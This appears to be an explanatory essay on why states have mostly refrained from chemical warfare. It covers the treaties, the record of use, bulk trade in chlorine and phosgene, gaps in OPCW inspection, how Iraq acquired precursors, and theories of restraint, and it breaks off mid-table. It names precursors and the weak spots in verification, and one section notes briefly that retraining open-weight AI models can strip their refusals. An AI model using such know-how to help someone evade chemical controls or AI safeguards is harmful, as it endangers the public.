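# Why states have mostly refrained from chemical attack although toxic chemicals are traded in bulk

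## Chemical weapons, the treaties against them and the record of use

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, or an ingredient of one, intended for poisoning people, together with any munition designed to deliver it. Armies first used such weapons on a large scale in the First World War. Manufacturers still produce two of that war's main gases, chlorine and phosgene, by the million tonnes for ordinary industrial use. Waterworks disinfect with chlorine, and chemical firms turn phosgene into plastics and pesticides. Governments with a chemical industry have therefore seldom lacked the means to make poison gas. Yet in the many wars that states have fought since 1918, only a handful of governments have certainly used it.

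How few is "a handful", and what counts as use? The answers depend on a legal definition that is wider than most people expect.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

The current definition of a chemical weapon depends more on purpose than on chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, covers every toxic chemical and every precursor (a substance used to make a toxic chemical) unless the holder wants it for a purpose the treaty permits. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the stated peaceful purpose, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. A cylinder of chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when an air force loads it to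 drop on a town. A shell designed for toxic filling is also a chemical weapon, even if it is empty and stored apart from the chemical.

The treaty lists chemicals in schedules to guide inspections, but its ban also covers chemicals that are not on them. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that somebody had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine, a toxin that comes originally from a South and Central American frog and appears on no schedule. The Director-General answered that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether an animal or a laboratory produced it, and he repeated this to member states in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Russia has replied with diplomatic notes.

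Specialists classify chemical agents by what they do to the body. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene injure the lungs, which fill with fluid until the victim in effect drowns. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard (mustard gas) burn the skin, eyes and airways. They injure many people, often permanently, but kill only a small share of them. Nerve agents such as tabun, sarin and VX block an enzyme that the nervous system needs to switch off its signals. This overstimulates muscles and glands, and a high dose causes seizures, paralysis and death. The OPCW also lists blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, which stop cells from using oxygen, and riot control agents such as CS tear gas, which briefly irritate the eyes and airways.

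Chlorine and phosgene are bulk commercial products. Sulfur mustard and the nerve agents have almost no civilian use, but some of their precursors do.

### From the Hague to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The first treaty came before any army had an effective gas weapon. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, a group of states agreed to give up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (*Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross). The promise covered only projectiles, bound the signatories only in wars among themselves, and lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. German troops began the gas war at Ypres in April 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, which are not projectiles.

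After the war the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, hold or import poison gas. In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that banned its use, but France would not ratify it because of the clauses on submarines, so it never came into force. On 17 June 1925 delegates at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It entered into force on 8 February 1928, and by April 2025 it had 146 parties.

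The Protocol is barely a page long and does not restrict making or storing gas. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) that it works as a contract, in which the parties bind themselves only "as between themselves". A state that suffered a gas attack could therefore answer with gas, and no party owed anything under the Protocol to a state that had not joined, to a colony or to a rebel group. Many governments spelled this out when they ratified. France did so in 1926, and Britain also reserved the right to set the Protocol aside if its enemies broke it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, takes the usual view that the reservations and the contractual form together made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement, with no inspectors to check compliance. The United States and Japan were the main powers that had not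 joined before the Second World War, according to the introduction to *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*, an online edition of the text. Japan ratified in 1970 and the United States in 1975.

Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations. Zanders reports that most countries and legal scholars now regard the ban on use as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

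The CWC, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, closed the gaps that the Protocol had left. Under *Article I General Obligations* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, to prepare militarily for their use, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any it has. Because the ban applies under any circumstances, a member attacked with gas no longer has the right to retaliate with gas. The same article forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare, but police may still use them at home.

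The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties as of December 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Four states remain outside the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

In 2023 the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared, but some declarations may be incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over what it said was its whole arsenal, and inspectors have been finding gaps in that account ever since. By March 2026 they had resolved 7 of the 26 problems they had identified in Syria's declarations, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have played some part in the former government's programme. Older abandoned weapons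 are also a problem. In November 2026 China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying the gas munitions its army left behind in 1945, according to a Xinhua report in Global Times, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

### Who has used them

Archives, international investigators or the user's own later admission establish repeated use of gas by government forces in five wars.

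| War | Years of use | User | Main agents | Treaty position of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1915–18 | Germany first, then France, Britain, Russia, Austria-Hungary, the United States and others | Chlorine, phosgene, sulfur mustard | 1899 declaration, on projectiles only; the United States had not joined |
| Italy's invasion of Ethiopia | 1935–36 | Italy | Sulfur mustard | Party to the Geneva Protocol, as was Ethiopia |
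| Japan's war in China | 1937–45 | Japan | Irritants, sulfur mustard, lewisite (another blister agent) | Had signed the Protocol but not ratified it |
| Iran–Iraq War | 1983–88 | Iraq, against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians | Sulfur mustard, tabun, sarin | Party to the Protocol, as was Iran |
| Syrian civil war | 2013–18 | The Assad government | Sarin, chlorine | Party to the Protocol, and to the CWC from October 2013 |

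Syria is the most recent case and the only one since the OPCW was founded. United Nations inspectors confirmed in 2013 that someone had fired sarin into Ghouta, a suburban district of Damascus, but their mandate did not let them say who. The OPCW later gained a team that could assign responsibility, but only in Syria. Its first report, in 2020, held government forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The OPCW's governing council of 41 states backed a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The team's fifth report, in January 2026, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016,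 injuring 35 people. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, lower than a criminal court would require. The government that replaced Assad's has opened sites and archives to inspectors. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the member states restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021.

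Besides these five wars, there is a longer list of smaller or less certain cases. Historians generally accept that Spain dropped mustard gas on Berber rebels in Morocco in the 1920s and that Egypt gassed villages during Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, though Egypt denied it. British aircraft dropped irritant-gas bombs on Bolshevik positions in northern Russia in 1919. It remains disputed whether Iran ever retaliated against Iraq with chemical weapons. Some accusations have come to look doubtful. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins over Laos and Cambodia, but many scientists came to think that this "yellow rain" was bee droppings.

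Nobody disputes that American forces in Vietnam used CS tear gas and herbicides on a very large scale, but Washington maintained that the Geneva Protocol covered neither. The CWC has since banned the use of tear gas as a method of warfare. It is less firm on herbicides, because the ban on their use in war appears only in the preamble.

Chemical weapons use has been alleged in three current wars. In Ukraine, where each side accuses the other, OPCW experts have confirmed CS in several battlefield samples. They have not said who used it, because no decision of the member states empowers them to. In Sudan, the army is accused of using chlorine against its opponents in the civil war. As of March 2026 the OPCW had received no request with enough substance to act on, and its staff may not open an inquiry without a request. Sudan will also leave the organisation's governing council in May 2027. allAfrica's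 *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) treats this as a setback for Sudan, but Rwanda, which faces no such accusation, loses its seat in the same reshuffle, so the change is little evidence for or against the allegation. The newest allegation, which is unconfirmed, is from Yemen, where government forces reported suffocation and loss of consciousness among civilians in Taiz and blamed the Houthi movement, according to The National's *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (2026).

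Poison has also been used outside war between armed forces. States have used nerve agents for assassination, as in the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In the Holocaust, by far the largest case, Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, with carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, while its army had nerve agents but did not use them in battle.

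The claim that states have "mostly refrained" from chemical attack covers only the use of lethal or blistering agents by government forces as a method of war. It leaves out tear gas, assassination and the killing of prisoners, where the record is much worse. Within these limits, four governments have certainly used gas repeatedly since 1918 (Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria), and Spain and Egypt bring the number to six. Many more have had the weapons. Eight states have declared stockpiles to the OPCW since the CWC took effect in 1997, among them the United States, Russia and India, and others, such as Britain and France, had given theirs up before then.

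### Model weights

A similar question has come up in artificial intelligence. A large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Its developer sets them through long and costly training. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send in requests, and it can then refuse some of them, watch for abuse and close accounts. Or it can publish the file, which is known as releasing open weights. Anyone with suitable computers may then run the model in private, retrain it (which can remove the refusals the developer built in) and pass on copies that nobody can recall. Researchers, small firms and governments wary of foreign suppliers benefit greatly from such releases. The worry is about models that could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological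 weapon. Like chlorine, such a model would have mostly lawful uses and would be hard to keep from the few people who want to misuse it. With chlorine, the most important restraint is that governments which already hold it do not use it on people. With model weights, restraint can come earlier, because a developer can decide not to publish them, and the question is whether a norm like the one against gas could come to govern that decision.

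## Chlorine, phosgene and precursors in legal trade

Trade figures show that governments could easily get the materials for poison gas, so a lack of materials alone does not explain why they have mostly refrained from using it.

Kokel (2026), in *Chlorine is involved in the production of 55–60% of all commercial chemicals*, puts world chlorine capacity at about 92 million tonnes a year in 2024 and consumption at more than 100 million tonnes in 2023. Plants could not have supplied that much, so the capacity figure is safer, and true output is probably somewhat below capacity. *January 2025 Chlorine production* (2025), a bulletin from the European producers' association Euro Chlor, gives European output for that month as 724,438 tonnes, or a little over 23,000 tonnes a day. By the usual estimates, all the armies of the First World War together released somewhat more than 110,000 tonnes of gas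 of every kind, a weight of chlorine that European plants now make in about five days.

Demand for chlorine follows the building trade because the largest use of chlorine is in making PVC, the plastic used in pipes and window frames (IHS Markit, 2023). Little chlorine goes to waterworks.

Figures for phosgene are rougher, since the firms that make it seldom sell it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, puts American output at "several million tons", and the world total, including Chinese and European plants, probably exceeds ten million. Most phosgene is used to make foam. In 2021 about 55% of demand came from MDI, an ingredient of the rigid foam that insulates buildings and refrigerators, and about 27% from TDI, which goes into softer foams, according to the trade magazine Chemical Weekly (2024). Another 13% went into polycarbonate, a tough plastic used in electronic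 components, according to IHS Markit (2021). Most of the remainder goes into pesticides, medicines and specialty chemicals. IHS Markit expected phosgene demand to grow by 4.3% a year until 2026.

Phosgene is dangerous to move, so manufacturers often make it where they need it, according to the market-research seller Global Information. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted about 569,000 tonnes of international shipments in 2023 for the group of chemicals that includes phosgene. Even if all of it had been phosgene, that would be a small part of American phosgene production. Chlorine travels more, because waterworks and smaller factories buy it as a pressurised liquid in cylinders and tank cars. But Argus Media's *Chlorine Analytics* (2024) reports that only a small fraction enters regional trade, and that the cross-border business is in products made from it. A country with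 a large chemical industry therefore has a domestic supply that foreign exporters cannot cut off.

### Chlorine under the general purpose criterion

The CWC leaves nearly all of this trade unrestricted. Chlorine is on none of its schedules, and members do not have to report how much they make. The general purpose criterion still covers chlorine.

Anyone who holds chlorine must therefore have a permitted purpose. Article II of the treaty, in the text the OPCW publishes, recognises four kinds: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical attack; military uses that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. A waterworks and an army that chlorinates its drinking water both clearly qualify, and a laboratory may keep a little chlorine for testing gas masks.

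The rule on quantity also matters here, because a waterworks can justify holding many tonnes of chlorine that an infantry depot with no water to treat could not. On his site The Trench, Zanders points out that chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when it is used in war, in a terrorist attack or in any other act meant to harm a person or an animal. He adds that the treaty has to cover toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet, which a fixed list could not do.

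This breadth makes violations harder to detect. No laboratory test can tell a lawful cylinder of chlorine from an unlawful one, and plants that make only chlorine and caustic soda are not routinely inspected, because the treaty's category for unlisted chemicals covers only carbon compounds. Evidence of a violation has to come from an adapted munition, an unexplained stock or an attack. When the Syrian government used chlorine as a weapon, investigators had to work backwards from the attacks.

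### Schedules and inspections

The treaty adds reporting and inspection for chemicals more closely tied to weapons programmes. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sorts these chemicals into three schedules by their importance to weapons and how much industry uses them. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are in Schedule 3. The inspection thresholds below come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for firms expecting an inspection, and the site counts come from the OPCW's annual report.

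| Group | Contents | Output that opens a site to inspection | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard | Any declared production | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Precursors and some toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical; processing and consumption also count | 229 | 42 |
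| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in bulk | More than 200 tonnes a year | 374 | 10 |
| Other plants | Organic chemicals on no schedule | More than 200 tonnes a year | 4,441 | 137 |

A phosgene maker has to declare its site well before inspectors may come. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a declaration when a plant produces, or expects to produce, more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The site then reports its output in broad bands, the highest of which is "above 100,000 tonnes". Inspectors give at least five days' notice and normally stay no longer than 24 hours. In particular, they confirm that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents or mustard. The inspections are not meant to track where each tonne of phosgene went.

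Inspections are also rare. The 200 industry inspections in 2024 covered about 4% of the 5,072 sites open to them, and at that year's rate a typical Schedule 3 site would have a Schedule 3 inspection about once every 37 years. Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. In March 2026 its Director-General told its governing council that inspectors had again completed 200 in 2025 and that he planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. He also warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from carrying out the 2026 plan.

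In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the formal term for doubts they could not settle on site, though 11 visits raised issues that needed more attention and 108 ended with a recommendation to add information to the declaration. No member has ever requested a short-notice challenge inspection, although any member that suspects another of cheating can demand one and only a three-quarters majority of the governing council can stop it.

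In 2023, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. Of these, 567 showed discrepancies, typically because the exporter's and importer's figures did not agree. Differences in how countries keep their records probably explain most of the mismatches, but they make it hard to spot a diverted shipment from the declarations.

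Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries if the buyer's government certifies the end user and the use and promises not to pass the goods on. In 2023, seven members exported four such chemicals to three non-member states.

### How Iraq bought its precursors

None of these controls existed when Iraq built its arsenal during the war with Iran. Iraq had oil money and a small chemical industry, and it imported most of what it lacked. It made many of these purchases through the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, a plausible customer because making pesticides and making chemical weapons require many of the same goods. West German companies supplied equipment and buildings for the main production complex, near Samarra.

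Iraq's best-known purchases were of thiodiglycol, a sulfur mustard precursor also used by textile dyers and ink makers. In 1983 a Dutch trading company, KBS, obtained about 500 tonnes of it from the Belgian plant of the American firm Phillips Petroleum and sent it to Iraq. When KBS placed another large order, Phillips became suspicious and refused. Few of these sales broke any law at the time. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had produced a total of about 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents.

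In March 1984 a United Nations team confirmed that Iraq was using gas, and several Western governments began to require export licences for some precursors. Each drew up its own list, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. Australia proposed that exporting states align their rules, and in June 1985 fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels for what became the Australia Group. The group now has more than forty members and is not based on a treaty. Members agree on common lists, tell one another when they refuse a licence, and undertake not to make a sale that another member has refused. Governments outside the group have long complained that it lets rich countries decide what poorer ones may buy, even when the poorer ones have accepted the CWC and its inspectors.

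The Australia Group made Iraq's purchasing harder but did not stop it. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, bought more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq in the second half of the Iran-Iraq War. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at American request, but he fled to Iraq and lived there until the 2003 invasion, when he returned to the Netherlands. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew the Iraqi government intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009 because the case had lasted too long.

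Thiodiglycol was a lawful product, and van Anraat's guilt depended on what he knew about its destination. The judges found that he kept delivering it although he understood that Iraq would turn it into mustard gas. Their reasoning is close to that behind the general purpose criterion, applied to a seller under the ordinary law of war crimes.

### Why manufacturers backed the treaty

Scandals of this kind made the CWC attractive to the companies it would regulate. Firms that sold dyes and plastics did not want to be named in reports of gassed villages, and they had no legitimate weapons market to lose. In 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra, where industry representatives declared their support for a complete ban. Trade associations then advised the negotiators, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections. Between the world wars, by contrast,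 the American chemical industry had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol.

The companies mainly worried that inspectors would take trade secrets, and the rules they helped shape take this into account. According to the UK government's guide, an official escort team will protect firms' confidential information, limit disruption and keep inspectors within the terms of the treaty. The guide also says Britain consulted its chemical industry intensively before the CWC took effect.

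Countries also had a financial reason to join the treaty, because members would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders and exporters in countries that stayed out would lose sales. During the ratification debate, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, warned that up to $600 million a year was at risk if the Senate rejected the treaty. The estimate was part of its lobbying for ratification, which some smaller firms and several former defence officials opposed. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force.

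The chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker evidence of moral conviction than it appears, because manufacturers had to give up almost nothing they sold. They could still sell chlorine and phosgene, and they accepted declarations and occasional inspections in exchange for a better reputation and open markets.

### How far availability goes

Lack of chemicals does not explain why industrial states have mostly refrained from chemical attack. By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared at least one chemical site to the OPCW, and 35 of them had reported sites connected with Schedule 3 chemicals. Fourteen states have admitted to owning, at some time since 1946, a total of 97 plants that made chemical weapons or filled munitions with them. Five of those states converted 23 of the plants to peaceful production, which suggests how similar the two kinds of industry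 are.

The argument that supply does not explain restraint is weaker for poorer countries and for more potent agents. Chlorine and phosgene are older weapons, first used in 1915. A government that wants sulfur mustard or a nerve agent needs precursors that exporters now monitor, and a government without much chemical industry must find a foreign seller, as Iraq did. Lack of supply may well have held back some of these governments, but it is hard to say how many, because a country that tried to buy and failed has no reason to announce it.

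An army with a tank of phosgene still needs munitions, training and protective equipment to use it. A state that never acquired these may refrain from chemical attack simply because it has no choice. In that case, its record is poor evidence that stigma or fear of retaliation restrained it. But for an industrial state, the lack of preparation is itself a decision, perhaps made because its leaders found gas shameful or thought it useless. The most informative cases are therefore governments that had filled munitions and trained troops but did not use the weapons.

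## Three explanations of restraint and what each predicts

A government that has gas munitions and trained troops, and still holds back, must see some reason to. Scholars have offered three main ones: the enemy might answer with gas, gas might gain too little to be worth the trouble, or using it might bring disgrace. A simple inequality puts all three on one scale. A state uses gas if

b − r − s − a > 0

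where b is the gain from gas over the best alternative weapon, r the retaliation leaders expect from the enemy, s the punishment they expect from outsiders (sanctions, lost allies, a trial) and a their own aversion to gas. Each term stands for what the leaders believe when they decide, and they may be wrong. Both r and s are expected costs, so a terrible reprisal that seems unlikely can weigh less than a mild one that seems certain.

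### What each theory stresses

Deterrence theory explains restraint by the fear of retaliation. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) gives its usual conditions: the defender must be able to retaliate, must make the threat clear and must seem willing to carry it out. A state that uses gas first gains an advantage only until the enemy replies, after which both armies fight in masks and the cities of both sides are at risk. The record since 1918 gives this theory some support, because governments that used gas nearly always chose enemies who could not reply in kind.

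Deterrence is harder to credit for restraint in wars where the weaker side could not have retaliated with gas. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Some of these examples are weaker than they look. American forces used tear gas in Vietnam, and historians have since documented that French troops killed people with irritant gas in Algerian caves. Accusations that Soviet forces gassed Afghans were still unsubstantiated when Price wrote *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995). Even on a harsh reading, these armies did not regularly use mustard gas or nerve agents, and fear of retaliation with gas cannot be the reason.

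The utility theory holds that b is small or negative. The historian Bret Devereaux argues for it in a 2020 post on his blog ACOUP, *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* A mask and protective suit cost a modern army less than the soldier's rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. The best armies also win by moving faster than the defender can respond, and contaminated ground slows their own advance. They already beat static armies so heavily that gas could add little. On this view, only weaker armies have much reason to use gas, either against each other or to terrorise civilians, and Iraq and Syria both fit this pattern.

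Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation mattered much in the Second World War, since the powers were already fighting with everything they had. He finds it hard to imagine Stalin, with German troops near Moscow, holding back a war-winning weapon out of conscience or caution. The point about conscience is fair, but ruthlessness lowers a without changing r, so even a ruthless leader may avoid a step that would harm him more than it helps. Soldiers have not agreed that gas is useless, either. Price and Tannenwald argue that military establishments have often rated it favourably, and they name Dunkirk, D-Day and the Pacific islands as places where it would have been a great help.

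Stigma works through s and a. Leaders may refrain because other governments would treat them as criminals, or because they think people like them do not do such things. In its strongest form, stigma becomes a taboo. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005), a study of nuclear weapons, defines a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition against something people perceive as dangerous. Leaders under a complete taboo would never make the calculation, so the inequality could not describe them. The norm against gas seems to fall short of a complete taboo. Price and Tannenwald call the norms against chemical and nuclear weapons "contested", and they consider unthinking acceptance more typical of the nuclear one.

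Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), traces restraint to a military's organisational culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. An army devoted to rapid movement, for example, may neglect gas whatever weapons the enemy holds, so its officers judge *b* to be low, though outsiders might disagree. Michael Mandelbaum, in *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981), compared the stigma on gas with attitudes to nuclear weapons. As Price and Tannenwald read him, he begins with culture and institutions but ends by relying on an inborn human dread of poison, which would make *a* large everywhere.

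Price and Tannenwald find the idea of an inborn dread of poison implausible. Its main weakness as an explanation is that such a dread would hardly change, while behaviour has changed greatly. Armies fired gas shells for three years of the First World War but kept gas out of European battles in the Second. At most, an old horror of poison might help explain why gas attracted a stigma more easily than other new weapons did.

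An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell these theories apart. The units are arbitrary, and the army is the same in every row.

| Invented situation | b | r | s | a | Total | Does the army use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static front, enemy has gas, weak stigma | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | −4 | No |
| Static front, enemy has no gas, weak stigma | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Static front, enemy has no gas, strong stigma | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 | No |
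| Mobile and masked enemy without gas, weak stigma | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | No |

The army refrains in three of the four rows, because of retaliation in one, stigma in another and low utility in the last. A historian who knew only that the army did not use gas could not tell which of these was the reason. With strong stigma, neither outside punishment nor aversion would have been enough alone, so neither can be singled out as the cause of the restraint.

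### How stigma could change the other terms

Price and Tannenwald deny that the inequality's four terms are separate. Historians of the Second World War usually give three reasons why the main European enemies did not gas each other: mutual threats, a general abhorrence reinforced by the Geneva Protocol, and armies that were not ready. Price and Tannenwald ask why the armies were not ready. Officers had ordinary objections, such as doubtful value, extra supplies and a dislike of novelty. But most new weapons meet such objections, and armies rarely give one up altogether because of them. Price and Tannenwald conclude that the stigma made these objections decisive. It kept gas from becoming standard equipment, and an army gains less from a weapon it has not trained with.

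Price and Tannenwald similarly argue that leaders especially dreaded retaliation with gas because decades of diplomacy had set gas apart as a line that a government must not cross. Incendiary bombing and the sinking of civilian ships were also horrible and invited reprisals, yet the warring states did both. If gas had been just another kind of shell, its first use would not have been a special event, and leaders would have had no special reprisal to fear.

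If n is the strength of the stigma, the decision depends on b(n) − r(n) − s(n) − a(n), and a stronger stigma lowers b and raises the other three terms. In the last row of the example, b might be only 1 because the army had neglected gas out of distaste. If b would have been 5 without the stigma, the total would have been positive, and what looked like low utility was partly an effect of the stigma. For this reason Price and Tannenwald refuse to assign the norm a percentage of the credit, and call it a necessary but not sufficient condition for the pattern of non-use.

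The argument is stronger for b than for r. A stigma that keeps armies unprepared also keeps them from retaliating, which lowers r, since a leader who thinks the enemy unwilling to respond has less to fear. The stigma may also leave armies short of masks, which raises b for an attacker. Stigma may therefore protect states when all sides feel it, but leave them exposed to an enemy who does not.

### Whether evidence could count against the stigma theory

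The stigma argument is flexible enough to be suspect. If armies refrain because gas seems useless, one can argue that stigma made it useless, and if they refrain out of fear, that stigma made them afraid. Even the use of gas can seem to fit. Price (2013) argued that the sarin attack on Ghouta was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides in Syria denied using gas and governments elsewhere reacted with outrage. In his view, a norm can survive a violation, depending on how violators justify themselves and how others respond.

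The norm explanation would be in doubt if a government used gas openly, defended it as an ordinary weapon and met with indifference or imitation. Price accepts that governments reacted weakly to Iraq's attacks in the 1980s, and he attributes this to an older habit of quietly tolerating gas outside the industrialised world. He may well be right, but the theory cannot be refuted if its defenders decide which wars the norm covers only after they have seen the reaction. Syria is also harder for the theory to explain than it looked in 2013, because the Assad government went on using gas after it joined the CWC. The reinforced norm did not restrain the government that had broken it.

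Timing offers a better test. If Price and Tannenwald are right, gas should have been stigmatised before militaries neglected it, and staff papers should show officers or ministers rejecting it because of the ban or the likely outcry. Papers that mention only wind, weight and cost would favour the utility theory or Legro's. Comparison with other weapons would also help, but Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that they did not study weapons that never attracted a taboo. They point out that machine guns slaughtered men in the trenches without either side agreeing to give them up.

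Similar doubts about testing arose in a wider dispute among political scientists. Desch argued in *Culture Clash* (1998) that cultural theories can at best supplement realism, the view that states act mainly on power and material interest. He wanted them to outperform realism in the cases least favourable to culture. In *Isms and Schisms* (1999), Duffield, Farrell and colleagues replied that material factors can be just as hard to define and measure as cultural ones, and John Duffield accused Desch of a double standard for not setting realism an equally hard test.

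Duffield's complaint applies to gas. A deterrence theorist can rescue a failed prediction by widening "retaliation" to include bombing or a reply by an ally. Someone who thinks gas had low utility can argue in a circle that it cannot have been worth much because nobody used it. To avoid this, historians have to estimate each term from evidence other than the outcome: field trials and staff studies for b, intelligence about enemy stocks for r, diplomatic records for s, and private papers for a. Such evidence can support or refute the claim that stigma held back preparation. The claim that the whole pattern depended on the taboo is much harder to check, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the taboo never arose.

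### A limit without moral force

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the same restraint with very little appeal to morality. Enemies who cannot negotiate need a limit that each can recognise and expect the other to recognise. "No gas" is such a limit, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A more elaborate rule might have suited one side or even both, but neither could rely on the other to guess it. Schelling wrote that the authority of such a limit lies "in the expectations themselves". A government that breaks it faces a reply in gas and also risks losing the only rule both sides understood, with no other line at which the fighting can settle. That second risk adds to r in the inequality.

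In this explanation, treaties and public opinion matter mainly because they point both sides to the same limit. In his later book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling writes that the Geneva Protocol does not itself explain why gas went unused. It gave the warring states an agreement they could choose to keep, under the threat that a violation would be answered in kind.

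Tannenwald objects that such focal points are not natural. People had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it against new technology, and which lines seem obvious depends on culture and politics. Schelling could accept much of this, since he too says that limits rest on tradition. But he thinks tradition lets each side predict what the other will probably do, while Tannenwald thinks it also shapes what leaders believe is right, and so what they want.

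The explanations differ over what happens after somebody breaks the rule. Schelling expected that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would largely and permanently discredit the limit on using them. The limit on gas recovered after the First World War and Italy's attacks on Ethiopia, and the European powers did not use gas in battle against one another in the Second World War. Schelling's theory can explain this if the Geneva Protocol gave them a new limit to coordinate on, but the recovery is easier to understand if revulsion at the earlier gas war helped to restore the limit. The explanations also differ over opponents who have no restraint to offer in return. An army fighting lightly armed rebels has no mutual bargain to protect, so Schelling's reasoning gives it little cause to refrain beyond concern for the precedent in later wars.

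### Where the predictions differ

Restraint between two well-equipped armies fits almost every theory, so the useful cases are those in which one term changes. But the terms seldom change one at a time. An enemy without gas often has no masks either, so r falls as b rises, and deterrence and utility both predict more use. Rebels and civilians usually lack protection as well, though rebels who scatter and hide may be hard to hit with any weapon. For these groups, the stigma explanation's prediction depends on whom the stigma covers. If it covers all victims, they should be as safe as soldiers. If it covers only wars between states that regard each other as civilised, as Price and Tannenwald say it long did, rebels and colonial subjects should suffer more.

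Secrecy helps to separate the two parts of stigma. A government that can hide its responsibility for an attack escapes punishment by others (s) but not its own aversion to gas (a). If attacks become more common when blame is hard to establish, leaders fear punishment more than they dislike gas. Denials by a guilty government also suggest fear of punishment, because a government that denies an attack expects others to care.

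The table starts from a mobile war between two states that both have gas and masks, and shows the change each theory predicts when one condition differs.

| Theory | Enemy cannot retaliate | Front is static | Victims are rebels or civilians | Attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence in kind | More use | Little change | More use, since they rarely have gas | More use, if the victim cannot tell whom to hit back |
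| Low military utility | No change, unless the enemy also lacks masks | More use | More use where they are unprotected and cannot move away | Little change in battle |
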